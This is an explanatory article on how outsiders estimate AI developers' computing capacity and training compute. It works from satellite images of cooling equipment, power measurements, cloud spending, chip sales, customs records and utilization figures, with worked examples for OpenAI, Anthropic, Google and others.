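When a data center's owner discloses nothing, the most useful evidence is usually the cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the machines that remove it usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them.

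Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans and floor area. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, then gives the heat that each unit can remove:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The calculation includes a cooling overhead because the cooling units also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. Multiplying the result by peak PUE gives facility power.

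One building at the Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these figures. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 megawatts under standard industry conversions.

Agreement that close is unusual. The product specifications imply that true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had a reference value, such as a known number of chips, the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of it. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so those percentages probably overstate its accuracy. Epoch AI also says that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. If the errors follow a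 bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimate will be within a factor of about 1.5 in 90% of cases.

The model also depends on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though a single data centre can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

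Permits and grid equipment provide separate checks. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough to power the whole site, but this is increasingly not the case at the largest sites, where total generator capacity can be much less than peak power. Substations are also visible from above. At Colossus, the utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation, so an analyst could infer about the same for another of similar size. The utility later confirmed that it would supply that much. Cooling equipment alone gave a less precise estimate there, 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

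Combining sources narrows the range. Epoch AI had six estimates of the facility power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, some from direct reports and some from its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Satellite images can also show whether a building exists yet. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists found the steelwork only nearing completion in August. Images can't show the chips themselves, however. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted that satellites could reveal much about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. Epoch AI's results answer the doubt about power capacity fairly well,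 but it still identifies chip types mostly from knowledge of who bought what.

Incomplete coverage would be a bigger problem for a regulator looking for undeclared training runs. Epoch AI estimates that its dataset covered 46% of the world's working AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The dataset concentrates on the largest sites in the United States and omits many sites below 100 megawatts.

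### What the servers really draw

The calculations so far use manufacturers' maximum power ratings for their servers. That is reasonable when the starting figure is also a capacity. When the starting figure comes from a meter, it underestimates the number of chips, because servers in use draw less than their rating.

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference for eight-H100 servers, which Nvidia rates at 10.2 kilowatts each. It combined readings from one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with benchmark results published by a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, for runs on up to 64 servers. The nine workloads included training runs for language models and image classifiers.

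The highest average draw was 7.79 kilowatts, 76% of the rating, in a run training a version of Meta's Llama. A GPT-3 run on 512 chips averaged 7.67 kilowatts. The lowest average was 4.6 kilowatts, for an image classifier that kept its chips waiting for data. No reading in any workload exceeded 8.76 kilowatts. The Brookhaven server reached 8.4 kilowatts in a stress test that pushed every processor to its maximum, and drew 1.8 kilowatts when idle.

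Suppose 20,000 H100s train a model for 90 days. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that the site would use 49 gigawatt-hours, compared with 68 if every server ran at its rated power. An outsider who saw 49 gigawatt-hours on the electricity bill and assumed the servers ran at rated power would infer about 14,400 chips, missing more than a quarter of them. Estimates based on a site's power capacity might also be too low, if operators know their servers draw less than their rated power and install more of them than the ratings would allow.

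Newkirk and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a server's power draw from the type of model and the number of operations in each training step. Its predictions of total energy were off by 11% on average, compared with 37% for estimates based on the server's rated power and 27% for estimates based on the rated power of the chips alone. On four workloads they had not used to fit the formula, the average error was 5%.

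These percentages are based on limited evidence. The largest run, GPT-3, lasted less than an hour, while commercial runs use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. All the servers had H100s, so GB200s, which are cooled differently, may not stay near 76%. Still, the error probably goes in the same direction for most large runs, and correcting by about 25% is much better than making no correction.

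### From energy to operations

A regulator with access to meters might hope to skip the chip count and convert energy directly into operations. Baker and colleagues describe this as one option for inspectors:

$$\text{operations} = \int P(t)\, \eta(t)\, dt$$

P is the power draw of the chips, and η is the number of operations they perform per joule at that moment. The meter measures P, but η has to come from a model of the chip and its workload.

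The H100s in the GPT-3 benchmark drew about 960 watts each, including their share of the server's power. At 40% of its 16-bit peak speed, such a chip performs about 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, so 10 gigawatt-hours would be enough for 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 20% utilization, the same energy would be enough for 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP if the power draw stayed the same, or 1.2 × 10^25 if it fell halfway to the idle level. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between the two estimates for 20% utilization.

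Newkirk and colleagues' formula can predict energy well from a known workload, but it is almost useless for estimating the workload from the energy, so it can't close this gap. It uses operations per training step, not per second, and the predicted power barely rises when that number is already high. For language models, raising the operations per step by a factor of 330 increases the predicted draw only from about 7.1 to 7.3 kilowatts.

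Several physical effects make η vary. A chip's operations per second rise in proportion to its clock speed, but its power draw rises faster, so it does fewer operations per joule at higher speeds. Some current leaks through the circuits even when they aren't calculating, and the amount depends on how well the chip can switch off unused parts. Cooling also matters because a hot chip has to slow down. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, which is tiny compared with the effect of changing the number format.

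Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to model η with small error bars for any given workload. But an inspector using the method doesn't yet know the workload. They suggest that a meter might yield only a "menu of options", such as one operation count if the chip was training and another if it was running inference. The operator would then have to show results that matched one of the options.

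A dishonest operator could declare less computation than it ran and still match the meter reading. In Baker and colleagues' example, one server could have done either 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and a second could have done either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator runs the 200-operation option on both servers but declares the 100-operation options, which hides half of the 400 operations. Baker and colleagues would accept only declarations in which the servers run about as efficiently as possible, but an honest operator may have good reasons to run them less efficiently, such as answering users quickly.

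Even an exact value for η would give the number of operations the chips performed, including any they repeated during training. To work out how many the model required, the inspector would also need to know or limit the amount of repetition. This is much less of a problem for inference, where chips don't normally repeat work in this way.

A few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, but the inspector then has to estimate the electricity used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, and subtract it from the total. Metering each chip separately avoids this, but may mean redesigning the servers to fit a sensor between every chip and its power supply.

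## From spending and chip sales to a number of chips

Analysts can also estimate a number of chips from a dollar figure. Listed companies publish accounts, and journalists sometimes obtain the cloud bills of private ones. The right conversion depends on what the money paid for.

| Dollar figure | Divide by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending on chips, servers and buildings | Price per chip, after subtracting everything that isn't a chip | Chips bought |
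| A year's cloud bill | Rental price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours | Average number of chips rented that year |
| Amortized cost of one run, which charges the run for the part of the hardware's life it used up | The owner's cost per chip-hour | Chip-hours in the run |
| Rental value of one run | The hourly price that the developer assumed | Chip-hours in the run |

Capital spending is easiest to use when it all went to one project. xAI spent $6 billion on Colossus in 2024. Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 or the similar H200 at about $28,200 that year, so the money could have bought at most 213,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that about 167,000 were running at the end of the year. The rest of the money must have gone on buildings, networks and chips not yet installed. The total is much less informative for a company like Google, which had more than $90 billion of capital spending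 in 2025, perhaps $12 to $13 billion of it on its own TPUs.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimates of what single training runs cost. It found that the amortized cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4. These cost estimates are calculated from chips and training time, or from an estimate of training compute, so converting them back into FLOP only recovers the original inputs. Figures from developers can add new information, but their scope is often narrow. For example, DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for its model V3 covered only the rental value of the final run.

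More recent work mostly estimates the computing capacity of whole companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers and builds on earlier datasets of how many chips exist and who owns them. The change is likely due in part to developers of closed models revealing little about individual training runs since early 2025. A company's capacity is easier to estimate, but the share of it used for a given run must then be estimated separately.

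### From a yearly bill to a year-end fleet

For a company that rents its chips, the conversion is

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{\text{spending rate per year}}{\text{price per H100-equivalent hour} \times 8{,}760}$$

Epoch AI used cloud spending to estimate Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2024, for which no power figure exists. It relied on reports in The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025.

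Neither total gives the spending rate on 31 December 2024. Spending was rising fast, so the rate that day was above the 2024 average and below the 2025 average. If it grew by the same percentage every month, the rate follows from the ratio of the two totals, r:

$$\text{year-end rate} = \text{2024 total} \times \frac{\ln r}{1 - 1/r}$$

With r = 2.72, this gives about $4.0 billion a year. Epoch AI's middle estimate is lower, $3.58 billion, because it assumes spending grew somewhat faster within 2025 than this average pace, and so must have started lower to reach the same total. Depending on the growth curve, the rate could be anywhere from $2.5 billion to $5 billion.

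Epoch AI then uses a price of $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour:

$$\frac{\$3.58\ \text{billion}}{\$1.95 \times 8{,}760} \approx 209{,}000\ \text{H100-equivalents}$$

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000 chips, or a factor of about 1.4 either way. The spending rate and the price contribute almost equally to this uncertainty, since each could be off by a factor of about 1.3. Dividing the $2.5 billion without the year-end adjustment would give 146,000 chips, a fair estimate of the average over 2024 but 30% too low for December.

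### What an hour of computing costs

The $1.95 is not an advertised price, and it is below the price of one-year H100 rentals, which fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less than those rates because it signed longer contracts and used many of Amazon's and Google's own chips, which are cheaper for the same peak speed. But a bill for "compute" may include storage or other services, which raises the apparent price of each chip-hour. Epoch AI's price range of $1.50 to $2.50 allows for both effects.

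Prices for different Nvidia chips have to be converted to a price per H100-equivalent. In an August 2025 survey by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, an H100 cost $1.30 an hour and a GB200 cost $3.30. The GB200 has 2.53 times the peak speed of an H100, so it also cost about $1.30 per H100-equivalent hour. The H200 cost $1.60 an hour, although its peak speed is no higher than an H100's. Customers pay more for its larger memory, which isn't included in H100-equivalents.

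A company that owns its chips has much lower computing costs than one that rents them. Epoch AI thinks Google may pay less than $1 per H100-equivalent hour for its TPUs, partly because no cloud company takes a profit. Suppose Google valued a training run at $40 million, using a rate of $1 an hour. The run would have used 40 million H100-equivalent hours. An outsider who mistook the $40 million for a cloud bill and divided it by a rental price of $2 an hour would estimate only 20 million.

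Recent contracts show how far an ordinary price can be from the truth. Google agreed to pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs. They are presumably from the Blackwell generation, which would make them about 280,000 H100-equivalents. A month has 730 hours on average, so

$$\frac{\$920\ \text{million}}{280{,}000 \times 730} \approx \$4.50\ \text{per H100-equivalent hour}$$

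An outsider who saw only the monthly payment and used a 2025 price of $1.50 would infer 840,000 H100-equivalents, three times too many. Prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which explains only a small part of the difference. Google may also be paying a premium for immediately available capacity. This threefold error is far larger than the factor of 1.3 that Epoch AI allowed for Anthropic's price in 2024, so a spending-based estimate for 2026 needs either the terms of the main contracts or much wider error bars.

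### OpenAI by spending and by power

OpenAI is the best test of the method, because reports of its cloud spending ($6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025) can be set beside the power capacity that it disclosed. Epoch AI made both calculations:

| Date | From spending (90% interval) | From power (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) |
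| End of 2025 | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) |

The 2025 results differ by only 6%. For 2024, the spending-based figure is 32% higher, and rounding in OpenAI's 0.6-gigawatt figure could explain at most 8 percentage points of that.

The timing of OpenAI's spending growth is a better explanation. If spending grew steadily between the two yearly totals, OpenAI was spending at a rate of $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024. Dividing that by the number of chips estimated from power gives a price of about $3.00 per chip per hour, which is high for 2024. But if spending grew 1.5 times as fast as the steady rate during 2025, OpenAI started the year at a rate of about $7.9 billion a year, and the price falls to a more ordinary $2.30.

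Later evidence also suggests that spending rose steeply towards the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Applying the formula to 2025 and 2026 gives a spending rate of about $27 billion a year at the end of 2025, compared with $24 billion if OpenAI had kept up its earlier growth.

Epoch AI uses the power-based figures as its main estimates. OpenAI stated its capacity at the end of each year, so the power-based method needs no assumptions about how spending grew between the totals.

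### Anthropic's bill and Anthropic's power

Spending and power figures don't always agree so well. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but the OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of the year implies that Anthropic had about 75% as much power as OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's capacity may have grown late in the year, its chips may have been cheaper or less efficient, or the two figures may be based on different accounting.

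Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of $12 billion a year. Its spending was still rising, so its rate at the end of 2025 was probably no higher than that. $12 billion is 44% of the $27 billion estimated for OpenAI, which is hardly more than Anthropic's share for the whole year, so growth late in the year explains little.

Lower efficiency also explains only part of the gap. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which have less computing capacity per megawatt than Nvidia's newest chips. Converting both companies' power into H100-equivalents lowers Anthropic's share from about 75% to 68%, still far above 44%.

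Cheaper chips could account for most of what remains. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI estimates from power, $12 billion a year works out at $1.15 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with about $1.78 for OpenAI. Paying 35% less seems believable for a fleet with so many custom chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, or $6,100 per H100-equivalent, while a GB200 costs its buyer around $14,700 per H100-equivalent. Amazon doesn't have to pass on the whole saving to Anthropic, but it could afford a large discount.

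Adjusting for the one accounting difference known to outsiders widens the gap. Anthropic pays for the computing that cloud companies use when they sell access to its models, which was roughly 10% of its total in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent computing at Microsoft. Excluding this computing from Anthropic's bill would lower its share of spending further, though the 1.4 gigawatts may also include it.

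Physical evidence supports the larger estimate of Anthropic's fleet. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic, with about 470,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 at the end of 2025, and probably another in Mississippi with about 200,000. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents from the two campuses. At OpenAI's price, $12 billion a year would pay for only 770,000 in total, which leaves little room for the large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rented.

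An estimate for Anthropic based on its cloud bill and an ordinary Nvidia price would therefore have been about a third too low, and an outsider who had only the bill could not have detected the error.

### Counting chips from sales

Sales figures avoid rental prices altogether. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and comments by its executives give a rough idea of how the revenue divides among products. For each product,

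$$\text{chips sold} = \frac{\text{computing revenue} \times \text{the product's share}}{\text{average price}}$$

The average price is the hardest part to estimate. Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers, and an H100 server costs about 38% more than the eight chips in it. Most buyers get their servers from other manufacturers, so server sales raise Nvidia's average revenue per chip by less than that. Epoch AI uses a price range of $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024.

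Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given sales totals that can be compared with Epoch AI's estimates. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China through October 2025. His figure for Blackwell was 6 million, but it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so it means 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, 8% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15% too few. Measured in H100-equivalents, the errors partly cancel, and the total is about 7% too low. Epoch AI suspects that it assigned some revenue to the wrong generation or set the Blackwell price slightly too high. It had also raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's figures, so the Hopper comparison isn't fully independent.

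Counting Google's chips takes an extra step, because Google doesn't sell them. It buys TPUs from the chip designer Broadcom, whose AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in 2025. Roughly 65% of that revenue came from custom processors, and Google accounted for perhaps 90% of that share, or about $12 billion. To estimate the price of a chip, Epoch AI estimates what it costs to make and divides by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin.

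The number of TPUs a given sum buys depends heavily on the mix of versions. Epoch AI's middle price is $4,100 for the sixth-generation v6e and $12,000 for the v7, so $12 billion would buy 2.9 million v6e chips or 1 million v7 chips. The v7 is also much faster, which is one reason to count computing capacity as well as chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between its second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their total capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

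Such estimates can be badly wrong when a company publishes neither revenue nor volumes, as with Amazon's Trainium2. In January 2026, Epoch AI used evidence from the campuses in Indiana and Mississippi to estimate a total of 2.5 million chips. That was about 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon said a month later had "landed". Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure, with an error of perhaps 10% because "landed" could mean either delivered or working.

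The new number lets us check the estimate of Anthropic's fleet. At 871 watts each, 1.4 million Trainium2 chips need about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts powered Trainium2 chips, Anthropic had about 58% of all Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI finds this plausible because Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer. If Amazon had announced only half a million chips, the assumption that half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2 could not have been true.

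### What customs records add

Import data can show which country the chips went to, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the silicon to its memory. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's share by number of chips is higher, about 18%, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. The average chip in China is therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

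Standard customs codes can't separate AI accelerators from ordinary processors and computers, according to World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*. The importing and exporting countries may also record different values for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion. An inspector who relied on Malaysia's records would have missed more than four fifths of the trade China recorded. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling.

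Import figures don't show which company has the chips or whether anyone is using them. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter mainland China. On paper, they have about as much computing capacity as xAI had in total at the end of 2025.

### From sale to operation

Even without a political obstacle, it takes time to put chips into use. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a firm that builds it into servers, and the servers then have to be installed in a data centre. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. Overheating racks delayed many GB200 systems for months in early 2025.

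The lag of up to two quarters in Epoch AI's models matters because the stock of chips grows so quickly that recent sales make up a large part of it. If the stock multiplies by g each year, and the lag is L years, then

$$\text{share of sold chips in operation} \approx g^{-L}$$

Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, 74% of all the capacity ever sold is in operation if the lag between sale and operation is one quarter, and 55% if it is two. Counting all sold capacity as operating causes a smaller error when growth is slower. With growth of 2.5 times a year, the shares are 80% and 63%. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were in operation with a lag of one quarter and 12 million with a lag of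 two.

Using a single lag for all chips can also mislead. Suppose a third of the chips are put to use at once and the rest a year later. When sales are rising fast, a third of the chips in the newest and largest deliveries are already in use, so applying the average delay to every chip would underestimate the number in use.

### Owning and using

Cloud companies own almost all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A register of clusters and their owners, like the one Erben and colleagues propose, would list these chips under companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, so a regulator would also need the rental contracts to tell which developer uses them.

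Google has the opposite problem. It owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had only some of them. Epoch AI first multiplies by 0.69 to allow for chips not yet in operation, which leaves 3.4 million. Google has said that about half its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

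$$3.4\ \text{million} \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.6\ \text{million H100-equivalents}$$

The 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, a factor of 1.6 either way. Epoch AI knows Google's total to within about 20%, so most of the uncertainty comes from how Google divides its chips. The interval for Meta's AI laboratory, 0.6 to 1.6 million, is similarly wide in relative terms because Meta also uses its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Meta's total includes a small allowance for rented chips because the company had begun signing its own cloud contracts.

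Renting also lets firms use chips located in other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity.

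The developer using a site can also change suddenly. Until May 2026, Epoch AI attributed all of Colossus 1 to xAI. Then Anthropic rented the entire site, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 kept the same owner and chips, so sales records and satellite images would not have shown the change of user.

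## From chips to operations: number format and utilization

Converting a number of chips into a number of operations requires each chip's peak speed and the utilization, which is the fraction of that speed that training achieves. Manufacturers publish a peak speed for each number format a chip supports, but developers of closed models seldom disclose which format they use. Data sheets don't list utilization. It tends to be lower in faster formats, so an outsider can't sensibly guess the format and utilization separately.

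### Peak speed by number format

An H100 can perform 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8, according to Nvidia's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, a 2025 guide to running a speed test. Data sheets also list 1,979 trillion for BF16, but that figure applies only if the chip can skip two of every four weights.

The GB200's 8-bit speed is about 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, 2.53 times the H100's, and its BF16 speed is about 2,500 trillion. Nvidia's newer chips can also train in a 4-bit format, which doubles the 8-bit speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, reaches 35,000 trillion FLOP/s in 4-bit training, 3.5 times Blackwell's speed. Blackwell chips such as the GB200 therefore reach about 10,000 trillion. An Nvidia table reproduced in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million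 times more compute in 10 years* lists Rubin's 8-bit training speed as 17,500 trillion.

An outsider could mistakenly use two other numbers from the same table. One is Rubin's 4-bit speed for inference, 50,000 trillion operations a second, which is 43% higher than its 4-bit speed for training. The other is its speed for 8-bit integers, as opposed to FP8's floating-point numbers. The table lists this as 18,000 trillion operations a second for a rack of 72 chips, or 250 trillion per chip, a seventieth of the FP8 speed.

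One H100-equivalent is the H100's peak 8-bit speed, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, so a capacity in H100-equivalents overstates what the same chips can do in BF16 by a factor of 2. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 8-bit. At 40% utilization, the whole fleet would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 20 hours in 8-bit, or 40 hours in BF16. The right multiplier per H100-equivalent is 989 trillion for a BF16 run and about 4,000 trillion for 4-bit training on Blackwell or Rubin chips, so the choice of format alone can change the peak speed of a fleet of Blackwell chips by a factor of 4.

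Even when the number format is known, a chip's achievable speed can differ from its published peak. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training language models with cheaper chips, tested several Nvidia products on a single large matrix multiplication, which is about the easiest work to do at full speed. The L40S, a data centre chip, reached 270 trillion FLOP/s out of an advertised 362 trillion, while two gaming cards exceeded their published peaks by 3% and 8%. For the H100, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that trained models on filtered data, cites a highest achievable speed of 794.5 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, or 80% of the peak. A BF16 utilization much above 80% on H100s would therefore suggest a mistake in the calculation.

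### What utilization counts

The "GPU utilization" figure in monitoring software only shows how busy a chip is. Erben and colleagues add that it doesn't distinguish between 16-bit training and 8-bit inference on the same chip, so an inspector couldn't calculate the number of operations from it.

Recomputation can also inflate a utilization figure. During the forward pass, a chip normally stores intermediate results that it will need in the backward pass. If memory is short, it can discard them and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the usual 6N operations per token to 8N, although the model still requires only 6N. Nvidia's training software Megatron-LM came with a formula for training time that uses the larger number, as quoted in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023):

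$$\text{training time} \approx \frac{8\,T P}{n X}$$

T is the number of tokens, P the number of parameters, n the number of chips and X the speed that each chip achieves. Because the formula has an 8 in place of the 6, X includes the repeated work. Utilization in the usual sense excludes that work, so a utilization figure based on X has to be multiplied by 6/8. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to estimating compute lists 43% to 52% for the Megatron-LM team's runs, which becomes roughly 32% to 39% after this correction.

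Attention causes a third ambiguity. A language model doesn't compare a token with later ones, so it needs to compare only about half of all the token pairs in a text. Some developers count the operations for every pair anyway. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports both counts for the same run, in which 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. The first row of the table gives the figure from the short formula, 6N.

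| Operations counted | FLOP per token | Utilization (of BF16 peak) |
|---|---|---|
| 6N only | 222 billion | 34.6% |
| With the attention the model needs | 250 billion | 38.9% |
| With attention for every pair of tokens | 280 billion | 43.7% |

An outsider who multiplied the chip-hours by 43.7% would get a total 26% higher than the 6ND formula gives, even with no error about the hardware. That difference is small compared with the others that arise in estimating compute from power. But it is close to the 30% margin that the European Commission allows developers, so a regulator that wants comparable figures should specify which operations to count.

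### Why chips fall short of their peak

Memory often can't supply numbers to a chip's processors as fast as they can multiply them. In training, this is manageable for the large matrix multiplications, because the chip processes thousands of tokens at once and uses each weight for all of them. It is worse for other steps, such as rescaling the results between layers, which perform very few operations on each number they fetch. Epoch AI noted in 2022 that processor speed had been improving faster than memory speed, so this problem tends to grow with each generation of chips.

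Chips also have to exchange data. A large model doesn't fit into the memory of one chip, so developers divide it among many, and the chips send each other intermediate results and adjustments to the weights. Mixture-of-experts models add to this traffic, because the router may send a token to experts on several servers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this communication would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's engineers avoided most of the delay by having the chips compute on one group of tokens while transferring another. However, some of each chip's processors have to manage the transfers and can't do arithmetic meanwhile.

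In these models, the router can also send too many tokens to one expert, making the chip with that expert a bottleneck while the other chips wait. DeepSeek adjusts the router after every training step, making overloaded experts slightly less likely to receive tokens and underused ones slightly more likely.

Some waiting is unavoidable when developers split a model by layers, with each group of chips passing its results to the next, as on an assembly line. The last group has nothing to do at the start of each training step, and the first group has nothing to do in the middle, until the error signals come back. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, gives the ratio of idle time as

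$$\text{idle ratio} = \frac{P - 1}{V \times M}$$

where P is the number of groups of chips in the line, V is the number of separate stages that each group handles, and M is the number of small batches that pass through the line in one training step. A longer line means more idle time, while more small batches mean less. For DeepSeek-V3, idle time of this kind took 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second step, or about 10%.

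The formula also helps explain why utilization tends to fall as clusters grow. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, it kept the total batch at 16 million tokens and ran twice as many copies of the pipeline in parallel. Each copy therefore received half as many tokens per step, and utilization fell from 43% to 41%.

Failures stop the chips altogether. Training is synchronous, so all chips must finish each step before any can start the next, and one broken chip may force the whole job to restart. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about 78% of them because of confirmed or suspected hardware problems. A slow chip can be worse than a broken one, because it is harder to find and may delay thousands of others. Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, compared with 77% for Beam. Erben and colleagues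 expect a hardware failure about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

Most utilization figures that developers publish describe the speed while training is running. An outsider usually knows only the dates or the total chip-hours, which include the interruptions, and should therefore use a lower figure:

$$\text{overall utilization} = \text{utilization while running} \times \text{share of time spent on useful training}$$

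For Beam this gives 18% × 77%, or about 14%.

### Text generation in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lowers utilization further, because the model generates its attempts one token at a time, and the chip has to read the active weights from memory again for every token. A Rubin chip can read 22 trillion bytes a second, which is 44 trillion weights in a 4-bit format, at two weights per byte. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a chip generating a single text can perform at most 88 trillion FLOP/s, less than 0.2% of its 50,000 trillion peak for inference. To get near the peak, it would have to generate nearly 600 texts at the same time, even without counting the memory traffic for attention, which is separate for each text.

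*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that, in practice, each H800 chip in DeepSeek's service for users generates 1,850 tokens a second on average. The H800 is the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. At 2 × 37 billion FLOP per token, that is 137 trillion FLOP/s, or 14% of the BF16 peak and 7% of the FP8 peak. Each chip processes users' questions faster, at 4,026 tokens a second or 30% of the BF16 peak, because the model can process all the tokens in a question together.

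A developer doing reinforcement learning may be able to write more texts at once than a service that has to answer users quickly, so 14% isn't a firm guide. But Zhao and colleagues describe the speed of generating text as a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning, and most of the chips may be doing it. Suppose that four chips write at 14% utilization for every chip that updates the parameters at 35%. The average is then

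$$\frac{4 \times 14\% + 35\%}{5} \approx 18\%$$

Four to one is near the lower end of the ratio that Reflection reported for Beam's main reinforcement learning run. Assuming 40% utilization for such a run would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.2. Estimates for recent models should therefore use separate utilization figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning, if there is any evidence of how the developer divided the chips between them.

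### Assumed and reported values

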